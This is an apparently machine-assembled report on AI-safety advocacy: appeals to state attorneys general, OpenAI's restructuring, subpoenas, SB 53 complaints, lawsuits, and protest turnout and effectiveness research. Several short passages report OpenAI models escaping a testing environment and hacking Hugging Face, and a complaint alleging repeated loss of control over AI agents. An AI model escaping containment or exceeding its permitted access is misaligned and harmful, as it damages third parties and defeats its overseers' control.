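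Voters in most American states elect their attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, so a letter asking one to act works partly like a letter to a legislator. But an attorney general can also sue and demand documents. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, ordered OpenAI to name every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of its model testing. OpenAI could have ignored the same request from a nonprofit.

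Whistleblower filings depend on inside knowledge, so outside groups can seldom make them, though they can help an employee find a lawyer. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, to investigate whether the company's employment agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting problems.

Groups turn to officials largely because they have trouble establishing standing, the legal right to bring a case. In federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. The fear that AI will kill everyone is a poor basis for standing, since the harm hasn't happened and everybody faces it equally. California's courts are less strict in general, but private plaintiffs who use the state's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. The attorney general can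 use the same law without having lost anything. Members of the public generally can't sue a charity for abandoning its purpose, because policing charities is the attorney general's job.

### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. It later set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024, its board proposed turning that company into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would own shares but give up control. OpenAI was a Delaware charity based in California, so the plan needed the attorneys general of both states, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, to approve it or at least not oppose it.

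The consumer group Public Citizen had been writing to Bonta since January 2024. In a later appeal, *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, it argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit business since at least November 2023, and urged both attorneys general to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees and independent experts published an open letter asking both officials to block the restructuring. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, they argued that it would remove safeguards meant to keep the profit motive from controlling powerful AI.

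A coalition of nonprofit, labor and philanthropic leaders focused more on money. Its 29-page petition asked Bonta to investigate whether private interests, particularly Microsoft, were profiting from something OpenAI had promised as a public good, according to TechYes' *A new petition against OpenAI has been filed to the California AG*. An attorney general could probably use this argument more easily than one about extinction, because protecting charitable assets is a routine part of the job.

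Other critics sought to file briefs in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against the company. In December 2024 Encode, an AI policy nonprofit founded by young people, asked to file an amicus brief supporting Musk's request for an order to stop the restructuring. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to issue the order in March 2025 but offered an early trial. In April, twelve former employees also asked to file a brief. Drawing on firsthand knowledge that outsiders lacked, they said that OpenAI's leaders had cited the nonprofit's control of the company to recruit staff and win their trust.

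OpenAI conceded the central point in May 2025, when it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general's offices. This is better evidence of influence than most campaigns get, because the target itself named outside pressure as a reason. But Taylor had good reason to be gracious to officials who could still block the deal, and by "civic leaders" he may not have meant the campaigners.

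### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta and Jennings let a revised plan go ahead on 28 October 2025. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta said that his office had investigated for a year and a half and secured concessions on safety, the use of charitable assets and OpenAI staying in California. Under the final terms, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit board's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

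| What campaigners asked for | What they got |
|---|---|
| Keep the nonprofit in control | Mostly yes. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. |
| Block the restructuring | No. The company became a public benefit corporation and dropped its cap on investors' returns. |
| Reject the $100 billion stake | No. The nonprofit took about 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion. |
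| Investigate OpenAI | Yes, but Bonta's office had started before the coalition's petition. |

The nonprofit's control is also weaker than it looks, because nearly the same people sit on both boards. A director who approves a risky release on the company's board is unlikely to overrule it on the nonprofit's.

The attorneys general might have obtained much of this without any campaign. They would almost certainly have reviewed a transaction involving charitable assets of this size, and OpenAI's rivals were pressing them too. Meta, for example, asked Bonta in December 2024 to stop the restructuring. OpenAI also needed a deal, because some of its investors' money depended on finishing the restructuring by the end of 2025.

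Deaths among ChatGPT users then gave the officials a more immediate reason to demand safety terms. In September 2025 they met OpenAI's lawyers and wrote to its board. Value the Markets' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* describes their concern about the suicide of a young Californian and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. They called the deaths "unacceptable" and told the board that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, MLex (2025) reports. The former employees had also argued that the mission gave the officials power over safety. The officials may have got the idea from them, but lawyers who specialize in charities could easily have thought of it themselves.

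The campaign failed to stop the restructuring, but it probably made it harder for the officials to let the nonprofit lose control. The 2025 agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Drecksler (2026). But the agreement did not prevent a breach in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

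Musk's suit ended without settling whether the restructuring was lawful. After three weeks of testimony in spring 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The briefs could hardly have helped, because they were about OpenAI's mission and the case was decided on the three-year deadline for suing. According to the Miami Herald, Musk said he would appeal and warned of a precedent for looting charities, but the judge thought an appeal might be hard to win. The ruling doesn't establish that other founders may convert a charity, because it only addressed whether Musk sued in time.

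EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, went back to Bonta a week after the verdict. According to The Sacramento Bee (2026), it asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, compel OpenAI to produce documents on alleged conflicts of interest, and reaffirm that the new structure gave enough oversight of executives. An attorney general can reopen a matter, which a court usually can't do once it has ruled.

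### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A party to a lawsuit can demand documents from outsiders who may hold relevant evidence. In 2025, OpenAI used this power in the Musk case against at least seven nonprofits, according to Particle News. Six had no part in the case, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief.

In *OpenAI #15*, a post by thezvi, Nathan Calvin of Encode says a sheriff's deputy came to his door at dinnertime with a subpoena in which OpenAI sought all his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on AI safety. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Encode among the bill's sponsors. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, learned of his subpoena from a roommate's text. It demanded all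 his communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether its critics had coordinated with Musk and who funded them. The Decoder quotes Johnston as saying that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". OpenAI's questions about coordination and funding were legitimate in a lawsuit brought by a competitor, but messages to legislators about a transparency bill have little bearing on them.

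A small group with nothing to hide still has to pay for a lawyer or find one who will work for free. Some of the groups also said insurers had refused to cover them. Staying out of court did not protect six of the seven groups, which had never filed anything in the case. A group that plans to criticize a company by name should probably arrange insurance and legal help first, and assume a court may make it hand over its emails.

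But the subpoenas did not silence the critics. Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic, SB 53 became law, and Johnston later accused OpenAI of breaking it.

### Complaints under SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, though the law firm Steptoe notes that whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. Anyone else can only report what they find to the attorney general or the press.

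The Midas Project made its first allegation in February, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", a level at which its framework called for special safeguards against dangers such as a model sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company said that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which this one couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but Calvin replied that it didn't look ambiguous to him.

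Bonta's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Complainants should expect an answer like this, which leaves them unable to tell whether anyone is working on their complaint.

In September the Midas Project alleged at least three more violations. OpenAI had promised, in a framework published in May, to assess each new model in four categories of risk, including loss of control, and assign it a tier from one to three in each. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied and pointed to evaluations under a different framework, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't assess loss of control.

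The later complaint is stronger because an official can check it without deciding how autonomous a model is. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI systems, similarly recommends framing challenges around procedural rights instead of purely technical disagreements. The study is limited to well-documented cases, so it can't show how often this works.

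Neither complaint has led to a public penalty under SB 53. Even if the attorney general proved one violation for each of the three releases and a court imposed the maximum penalty, OpenAI would pay $3 million, which is trivial for a company of its size, so the embarrassment may matter more. Because companies write their own frameworks, they could respond to a successful complaint by promising less or phrasing their promises more vaguely.

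Building a complaint from public documents, as The Midas Project did, is still one of the few legal tactics that suit volunteers. A careful reader could compare the documents for every major release. SB 53 also covers companies other than OpenAI, but they get less of this scrutiny.

### The state lawsuits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of ignoring safety warnings and putting children at great risk. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance (roughly, conduct that harms the public). Eight more states sued on 14 October. Most of the state suits accuse OpenAI of misleading ChatGPT users about how safe its models are, according to Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*.

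Concern for ChatGPT's users appears to have driven these cases, and there is no sign that an AI safety group prompted them. Families had already gone to court. In November 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits on behalf of teenagers and adults harmed by chatbots, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Such cases have an identifiable victim with a provable loss, which safety groups usually lack.

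The Hugging Face hack then gave attorneys general a reason to act on the danger that safety groups talk about most. In August, fifteen of them, all Republicans, wrote to Altman demanding that OpenAI preserve records, protect whistleblowers and stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could do so safely. The letter relies on press reports and Hugging Face's account of the attack, and cites no safety group (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The attorneys general asked for this narrow pause about two weeks after the hack became public, without a long campaign to persuade them.

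California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major lab had identified.

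Safety campaigners' ideas are more visible in this complaint than in the earlier ones. It quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and mentions companies' attempts to have AI models build their successors. This suggests insiders' public warnings are useful to government lawyers, though the hack alone is enough to explain the suit.

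Vinyas points out that most of the earlier suits treat runaway AI agents mainly as something OpenAI concealed from its users, while California treats the owners of hacked systems and the wider public as victims. Some states asked for more than California did, including a halt to developing new models until outside experts had verified adequate safeguards. If a judge granted that, it would be close to the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race wants, but would apply only to OpenAI. California's claims, as Vinyas lists them, concern unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, so the Midas Project can't count the suit as a response to its complaints.

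### Speed, cost and the risk of losing

A letter to an attorney general takes a few hours to write, while a lawsuit against a large AI company can cost millions of dollars. Appealing to officials shifts that cost to the state but gives them control of the timing, the claims and any settlement. Bonta's review of the restructuring took eighteen months, but he sued within four months of the hack.

Even an attorney general can struggle to get information. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. A final judgment could take years, but OpenAI released three versions of its models just between June and September 2026. Garrett Baker, commenting on Vinyas's post, thought the suit would probably come too late to matter unless the state sought a preliminary injunction, a temporary order a judge can issue before trial.

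On 12 November, four nonprofits sued AI companies directly rather than wait for an official to act. Irreplaceable's education fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them. It alleges that five practices, including developing superintelligence, violate the Unfair Competition Law (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). No court had ruled on it by mid-November.

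The nonprofits will have to show that they lost money or property. They plausibly can, because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to countering an unlawful practice before it sued. It will be harder to show that the companies are acting unlawfully or unfairly, since no American law forbids building superintelligence.

If the trial judge dismisses the case, the ruling won't bind other courts. A loss on appeal would be worse, because it could stop other groups from using the same law against AI companies. Bonta's suit carries less of this risk, because he doesn't need to have lost anything and can argue about a particular hack without asking a judge to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence.

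## Marches, pickets and vigils

Outsiders are more likely to see street protests than any other part of the campaign. Protests are also easy for newcomers, who can join a march without knowing anything about the law or how AI models work.

In a march, a crowd walks along a route, often ending with speeches. Marches are meant to show how many people support a cause, so one that attracts thirty people can look like a failure. In a picket, a group stands outside one target, such as an office or a conference, and tries to speak to the people going in. Thirty people are plenty for this. A vigil is a quiet gathering, often held at night or repeated every week, that shows seriousness and persistence more than numbers. The White House Peace Vigil against nuclear weapons began in 1981 and lasted more than forty years, usually with only a few people present.

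Researchers know much more about large marches than about pickets or vigils. Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2023) write in *Protests* that large, successful protests attract most scholarly attention, although most protests are smaller and less successful. Every AI protest so far has been small by the standards of this research.

### Turnout so far

Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that only he and the organizer, Alistair Stewart, attended the group's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023.

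By 2026 the larger events were drawing hundreds of people. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts attendance at PauseAI's London rally on 21 November at around 1,000, though other reports said hundreds. On 5 December, Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion marched together in London, and PauseAI's Swedish chapter marched in Stockholm. *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (Techkoll, 2026), an AI-written summary of Swedish press reports, puts the Stockholm turnout at several hundred.

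| Date | Event | People | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Protest at Google DeepMind, London | 2 | Miller, quoted by Foot |
| February 2026 | March past AI company offices, London | About 300 (PauseAI has also said 500) | Organizers |
| September 2026 | Protest at Dreamforce, a software conference in San Francisco | About two dozen | Unconfirmed |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI rally, London | Hundreds to about 1,000 | Press reports, including Mills |
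| 5 December 2026 | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds | Mills |
| 5 December 2026 | PauseAI march, Stockholm | Several hundred | Techkoll |

These numbers are rough. Organizers like to report big crowds, and journalists often repeat the organizers' figure or make their own guess. Even for better-studied protests, estimates vary widely. National totals for the conservative Tea Party rallies of 2009 range from 440,000 to 810,000, depending on how researchers combine counts from three sources. An AI group could easily make its count more reliable by photographing the whole crowd at a set time and publishing the picture with the count.

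The events also differ in who came. PauseAI and Pull the Plug brought equal numbers to the February march, so only about 150 of the 300 were there for PauseAI. On 5 December, Pull the Plug invited people to march in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs, and many of those people may not want a pause.

### Does attendance double every seven months?

PauseAI UK said earlier in 2026 that attendance at its protests had doubled about every seven months since the chapter began, though it called the pattern very rough. The chapter's plan for a mass movement depends on such growth continuing.

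A doubling time of seven months doesn't fit the chapter's first protest. At that rate, attendance would have grown from two people in the middle of 2023 to about 48 by February 2026. The actual crowd was 300, which implies a doubling time of four or five months. But two people is a poor starting point for a growth curve, since one more person would have raised attendance by half.

The November rally is a fairer test because it came after PauseAI UK made the claim. Starting from 300 in February, a seven-month doubling time predicts about 730 nine months later. The doubling time that the two events actually imply is the number of months between them divided by the number of doublings, and it depends heavily on which reports one believes:

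| February count | November count | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,000 | 5 months |
| 500 | 1,000 | 9 months |
| 300 | 500 | 12 months |
| 500 | 500 | No growth |

Seven months is therefore plausible, but so are five and twelve. The calculation also uses only the largest events. A graph of every protest would include many small ones, and attendance would rise and fall with organizers' effort and the news.

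The news may be the bigger influence. Between the February march and the November rally, AI agents hacked companies and a researcher at Anthropic publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Foot reported in September that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Miller said that growth had been fairly steady for three years until "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". Nobody can predict the next such jump from a doubling time.

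Signing up is also much easier than marching. If the surge brought in at least 20,000 people, a crowd of 1,000 two months later included at most 5% of them, even if everyone in it was new. PauseAI UK has a sensible way to get more of the people who sign up to attend protests. It has found that people register more readily for a conference or talk than for a protest, so it schedules a protest close to each such event and invites everyone who registers for the event to join the protest.

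Even if the seven-month doubling time is right, it isn't very fast for a group that fears catastrophe soon. Growing from 1,000 people to a million takes ten doublings, or almost six years, which would put the million-person march in the autumn of 2032.

### How rain shows what a rally did

Rain can serve as a natural experiment on protests because it keeps people at home whatever their politics. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) applied this idea to the Tea Party movement. The movement held more than 500 rallies across the United States against government spending and taxes on 15 April 2009, the federal tax filing deadline.

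1. Work out how likely rain was. Rainy regions differ from dry ones in many ways, including politics, so the researchers used weather records from 1980 to 2008 to compare counties with similar chances of rain in April.
2. See where it actually rained. Of 2,758 counties, 588 had at least a tenth of an inch on the day. Among counties with similar chances, which ones got wet was close to a lottery.
3. Measure the effect on attendance. On average, 0.16% of a county's population protested. Rain lowered the share by 0.082 percentage points, or about half.
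4. Measure the effect on votes. In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, the share of the population that voted Republican was 1.04 percentage points higher where the rallies had stayed dry.

Dividing the effect on votes by the effect on attendance gives the number of votes per protester:

1.04 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 12.7

The published estimate, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 12.59 extra Republican votes for each extra protester, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 21. Democratic votes hardly changed.

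The division is valid only if lower attendance was the only way rain affected votes. Rain might also have made the rallies miserable for those who came, or discouraged reporters from covering them. In that case, the figure of 12.59 would include those effects as well as the effect of attendance. The comparison of wet and dry counties would still show that the rallies mattered, but not how much each person contributed.

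The method could also mislead because rain falls on whole regions at once, so the 588 wet counties are not independent observations. If one rainy region happened to swing left for other reasons, the analysis would wrongly attribute the swing to the rain. To check for this, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis using rain from 627 placebo dates, which were other April days between 1980 and 2008 with no Tea Party rallies. If rain on those days had often predicted the 2010 election as well as rain on the real date did, the original result would not have been good evidence that rain at the rallies affected the vote.

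The real date stood out, though by less than the headline statistics suggest. About 4% of the placebo dates showed a larger fall in the Republican share of the vote than the real date did, and about 9% showed a larger change in either direction. The rain was also not significantly related to the results of the 2008 election, which took place before the rallies. A real effect is therefore likely but not certain.

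### What the rallies changed

Where it stayed dry for the Tea Party rallies held on one day in April 2009, the movement had more local organizers, donations and protesters a year later than where it rained, and more residents shared its opinions. Members of Congress from the dry districts also voted more conservatively. Madestam and colleagues estimate that they cast about one extra conservative vote in 2010, out of the 24 that a conservative group scored. Democratic members from those districts were about nine percentage points more likely to retire.

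Madestam and colleagues think this pattern arose because the rallies brought together people who went on to organize in their own communities. Interviews with activists support this, since many local groups began with organizers who first met at a protest. The pattern is hard to explain if marches work mainly by showing politicians what voters want. A politician who knows it rained can work out that a march of 400 people would have drawn 800 in sunshine, so her estimate of public opinion should be about the same either way. Even if she were fooled at first, other evidence would correct her over time and the effect would fade, but it lasted.

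If the rallies worked that way, a march's effect on the people who take part may matter more than what it shows onlookers. A PauseAI rally where a hundred strangers exchange phone numbers could achieve more than a larger one where nobody talks. It also matters that the Tea Party met in hundreds of places, because someone who attended in Ohio met other people from Ohio, who shared a representative and could form a local group. A single march in London draws supporters from all over the country, so the people who meet there are less likely to live close enough to do the same.

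### The Women's March, Earth Day and Black Lives Matter

About three million people joined the Women's March in January 2017, the day after Donald Trump's first inauguration. Larreboure and González (2021), in *The Impact of the Women's March on the U.S. House Election*, tried the rain method but found that rain made no clear difference to attendance. They then used a computer to search 50 weather measures for the best predictor of attendance, which was unusual warmth. Fewer people marched where the day was warm for January, perhaps because the weather made other activities more appealing.

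Larreboure and González used temperature in place of rain and estimate that 1,000 extra marchers in an average county led to about 2,500 extra votes for women in the 2018 House elections. Republican and Democratic women gained about equally, and the Democratic Party as a whole had no detectable gain. White women received most of the extra votes. The researchers found that temperatures on the same date in earlier years, when there was no march, predicted neither attendance in 2017 nor votes in 2018. That is reassuring, but the study is less convincing than the Tea Party one because the researchers searched through 50 measures, which makes it easier to find one that works by luck.

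The first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, was larger than either, with 20 to 25 million participants. *Every Day is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2021) compared that day's rain in each place with the normal amount for the date. It measured effects on opinions, pollution and health, instead of votes, over the following two decades. People from places with unusually bad weather were less supportive of environmental spending 10 to 20 years later, especially if they had been under 20 at the time. Those places also had more carbon monoxide in the air and more babies with congenital abnormalities.

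The study passes its placebo test well, though it seems incredible that rain on one day in 1970 could affect babies born in the 1980s. In the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Hungerman calls rain on Earth Day "off-the-charts predictive" of child health, while rain on other days that April had no effect. The pollution result is weaker. Hungerman and Moorthy found no effect on ozone and other pollutants that spread over wide areas, and one positive result among several pollutants could be luck.

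Earth Day is a doubtful guide for AI groups. Much of it consisted of litter clean-ups, tree planting and lessons in schools, and its effects took years to appear. The difference in carbon monoxide became statistically significant only in the mid-1970s. Effects that depend on schoolchildren growing up would come too late for campaigners who think they have less than a decade.

In *Weather to protest*, Klein Teeselink and Melios report that the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, which followed the police killing of George Floyd, raised the Democratic share of that year's presidential vote. King's College London's *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact* gives the increase as 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points in counties with protests, compared with similar counties without them.

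The rainfall part of this study fails its placebo test. Rain in the fortnight of 29 April, about a month before the protests began, had nearly the same apparent effect on the vote as rain during them. Six of the nine comparison periods gave results that would normally count as statistically significant. This may be because places with a wet June often have a wet April too. But the protests can't have caused an effect that also appears with earlier rain, so the rainfall estimate doesn't establish that they changed the vote. Monthly voter registrations in 2,136 counties also didn't change in response to local protests.

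In a 2022 version of their paper, Klein Teeselink and Melios found that the usual rainfall calculation, which the other studies rely on, overstated the effect of protests about threefold because it ignored how neighboring counties influence each other. If the Tea Party estimate were inflated by as much, the corrected figure would be about four votes per protester, not twelve. The correction may go too far, however, because it removes any effect that spreads from one county to the next, which a campaign would want to count.

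All of these events were mostly peaceful. Evidence on riots is mixed. Larreboure and González cite some studies that found violence helped protesters get what they wanted, and another that found it pushed voters toward conservative candidates.

### Why a picket of 25 isn't worth 300 votes

The Tea Party and Women's March results can be combined if both are expressed as a change in vote share. When an extra 1% of the population protested, the Tea Party rallies raised the Republican share by about 19 percentage points, and the Women's March raised female candidates' share by about 10. Averaging the two, with more weight on the more precise study, gives about 12 points, with a standard error of 4. That makes an overall effect of zero unlikely, provided both studies are sound and no studies that found no effect went unpublished. Adding two hypothetical studies with no effect cuts the average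 to about 6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The two studies' estimates differ a good deal when counted in votes. The Tea Party study's estimate is 12.59 votes per protester, while the Women's March produced only about 2.5 per marcher. The combined figure does not mean 12 votes per protester, though it is easy to misread that way, partly because the Tea Party estimate is so close to 12.

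Multiplying the estimate of 12.59 votes per protester by the number of people at an AI picket is unsound for several reasons, none of which a more precise estimate would fix. For 25 people picketing Google DeepMind's office for an afternoon, the calculation gives about 315 votes, with a confidence interval of roughly 110 to 520.

No one can say which candidates the 315 votes would go to, because PauseAI is nonpartisan and ballots don't show which candidates support a pause. The Tea Party, by contrast, mostly backed Republicans, who ran in nearly every district. The Women's March favored neither party in the end, but voters could usually tell which candidates were women.

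The Tea Party estimate also applies poorly to the DeepMind pickets because it links protest turnout in a county to votes in that county. The picketers probably come from all over London and beyond, and few are likely to live in the constituency where they protest.

Most importantly, each Tea Party protester joined a national event. Hundreds of other rallies took place on the same day, national organizations helped local groups recruit, and the press covered the rallies as one story. The 12.59 votes measure what one more person added to that national event, so they don't show what the same person would have achieved without it.

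To match the Tea Party's average turnout of 0.16% of the population, a British protest would need about 110,000 people. PauseAI's November rally drew at most about 1% of that number, and a picket of 25 is about 0.02% of it. No rainfall study has data on protests this small. Researchers also can't use rain to evaluate a protest in one city, because there are no dry towns to compare it with. If a nationwide action such as the American walkout of October 2026 had enough local events, organizers could make a study possible by recording attendance in each town.

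### The dispute over small pickets

Supporters of small pickets can point to the two people who stood outside DeepMind in 2023, one of whom now runs a chapter that has held some of the largest AI protests in the world. Organizing a picket involves choosing a date, informing the police if necessary, writing a leaflet, recruiting a dozen people and talking to a reporter. A march of a thousand involves the same tasks, and it is better to make the first mistakes at a small event.

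A similar story comes from Earth Day. Walt Pomeroy, a geology student, led a river clean-up in the small city of Albion, Michigan, and later founded a confederation of more than 100 student environmental groups. But Hungerman and Moorthy, who describe his case, point out that he might have had the same career without Earth Day. Miller, too, might have become an organizer anyway, since he already cared enough about AI to attend a protest that almost nobody else did. People who held a two-person protest and then gave up are also much harder to find than those who kept organizing.

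Pickets also reach people whom a march might miss. Employees of an AI company have to walk past picketers at the front door, and a few may stop to talk. A picket of 25 people is enough to start these conversations, which might be impossible in a crowd of a thousand. They may or may not change what the company does.

The first argument against protests is that most small ones stay small, and even successful movements shrink quickly. Cantoni and colleagues found that movements that protested for more than ten days in a row lasted only 16 days on average. Within a week of a movement's peak, the number of cities with protests typically fell by 40%. Organizers who expect each picket to be larger than the last will usually be disappointed.

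A small protest can also make a cause look weaker than it is. Politicians and journalists judge a crowd against what they expected. Polls suggest that most people in several countries worry about AI, but someone who would otherwise have trusted them may see two dozen protesters and conclude that hardly anyone cares very much.

This risk depends partly on what the group calls the event. Advertising it as a "national march" invites people to judge it by its turnout, while a picket or vigil with the same 25 people may even seem well attended. A group that can't be sure of a few hundred people should probably hold a picket or vigil instead and avoid predicting turnout in public.

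A two-hour picket by 25 people also takes 50 hours of volunteer time, not counting travel or planning. In that time, they could send their MPs 1,500 emails at two minutes each. In ControlAI's campaign, roughly that many emails led to one signature from a parliamentarian. A picket that trains one good organizer is easily worth more than one signature, but a picket that only repeats last month's event for the same passers-by probably isn't. Many volunteers wouldn't spend those two hours writing emails, though, and a group that never meets in person may lose them.

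Cantoni and colleagues also report that people who discuss politics with friends and family are much more likely to protest. They don't show that the conversations cause people to protest, but a group could try asking each picketer to bring one friend next time. This would take little effort, and the group would soon know whether attendance was growing.

### Press coverage and public reaction

The February march in London got a lot of press coverage for its size. About 300 people took part, and MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal all covered it. AI protests of any size were still new, which probably helped, but that advantage wears off.

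AI groups don't seem to have published a count of articles for each event. They list their best coverage, which leaves out the protests that no reporter attended. Larreboure and González made a fuller count for the Women's March and found almost 8,000 articles from the three months before and after it, about 80% of them from after. They also looked for local reports of the protests in the counties with the most unusual weather, and found one for all but two. An AI group could make a similar count of its own coverage, including its small pickets, with a news database in an afternoon.

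A picket can get coverage if it coincides with a bigger story. On 15 September 2026, PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street, days after the warning about a 10% chance of extinction. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) began with the warning and then mentioned the protesters. Foot's report included photographs of protesters at the Downing Street gates and quoted Miller at length, including his argument that a pause would require less of people than fighting climate change, because nobody would have to stop using energy. It also mentioned sceptics who suspect that the warnings are a marketing ploy, and included Miller's response to them.

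The warning and the surge in sign-ups would have been news even without the picket, but the picket gave editors a picture and someone to quote, which may have been enough to turn a story about technology into one about a campaign. Its effect on the government is much less clear. The senior minister Louise Haigh said that day that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of AI, but she was at a trade union conference in Brighton and was responding to the same news as the protesters.

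Organizers can't control which part of a protest the press picks up. Pull the Plug called the London march of 5 December to demand democratic control of AI. Mills's article opened with giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and its headline named only Extinction Rebellion. Someone skimming it might conclude that climate activists had found a new target. The article also mentioned PauseAI's rally two weeks before the march, so readers could easily confuse PauseAI's demand for a moratorium with Pull the Plug's demand for public oversight.

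Nobody seems to have published a survey experiment on how people react to AI protests. In experiments on other causes, people who read about a peaceful protest tend to express more support for its aims than people who don't, but they give their answers right after reading, and the added support may not last.

Researchers could test fairly cheaply how photographs of AI protests affect public support. They could show 3,000 people the same short article about a proposed pause, with a photograph of 25 picketers for a third of them, a photograph of a thousand marchers for another third, and no photograph for the rest. They would then ask everyone whether they supported a pause and how many other people they thought did. With 1,000 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect differences of about six percentage points. If the picket photograph lowered support compared with no photograph,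 small groups would have good reason to keep photographers away.

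## Costumes, projections and other visual stunts

A visual stunt, such as a costume, a giant puppet or a street play, gives editors an image worth printing even when the crowd is small. A photograph of two dozen people holding placards mostly shows how few of them there are. A good stunt also makes an abstract risk easy to grasp at a glance, and it makes curious passers-by stop.

### From the prop to the reader

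Volunteers have to make the props. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* (2026) advertised a placard-making evening, with free food and supplies, three days before the London march of 5 December 2026. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* describes a woman at the February march who had spent six hours on a flag reading "AI is the thief of everything". No group seems to have published the cost of a stunt, but most of the materials are cheap, so the main requirement is probably volunteers' time.

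The organizers also need somewhere to perform. In England they normally have to give the police six days' notice of a march, but not of a stationary protest. A landowner can still object, and private owners control much of the area around Google's offices in King's Cross.

Some groups restrict what people may show at protests. PauseAI US consults the authorities before protests, assigns a volunteer to keep the sidewalk clear, and turns away signs with imagery that might suggest violence, such as blood, according to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Extinction Rebellion is less cautious, and its best-known performers wear red robes that stand for the blood people share with other species. The performers hoped people would "almost empathically feel and understand our message", according to Dazed's *The meaning behind Extinction Rebellion’s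 red-robed protesters* (2019).

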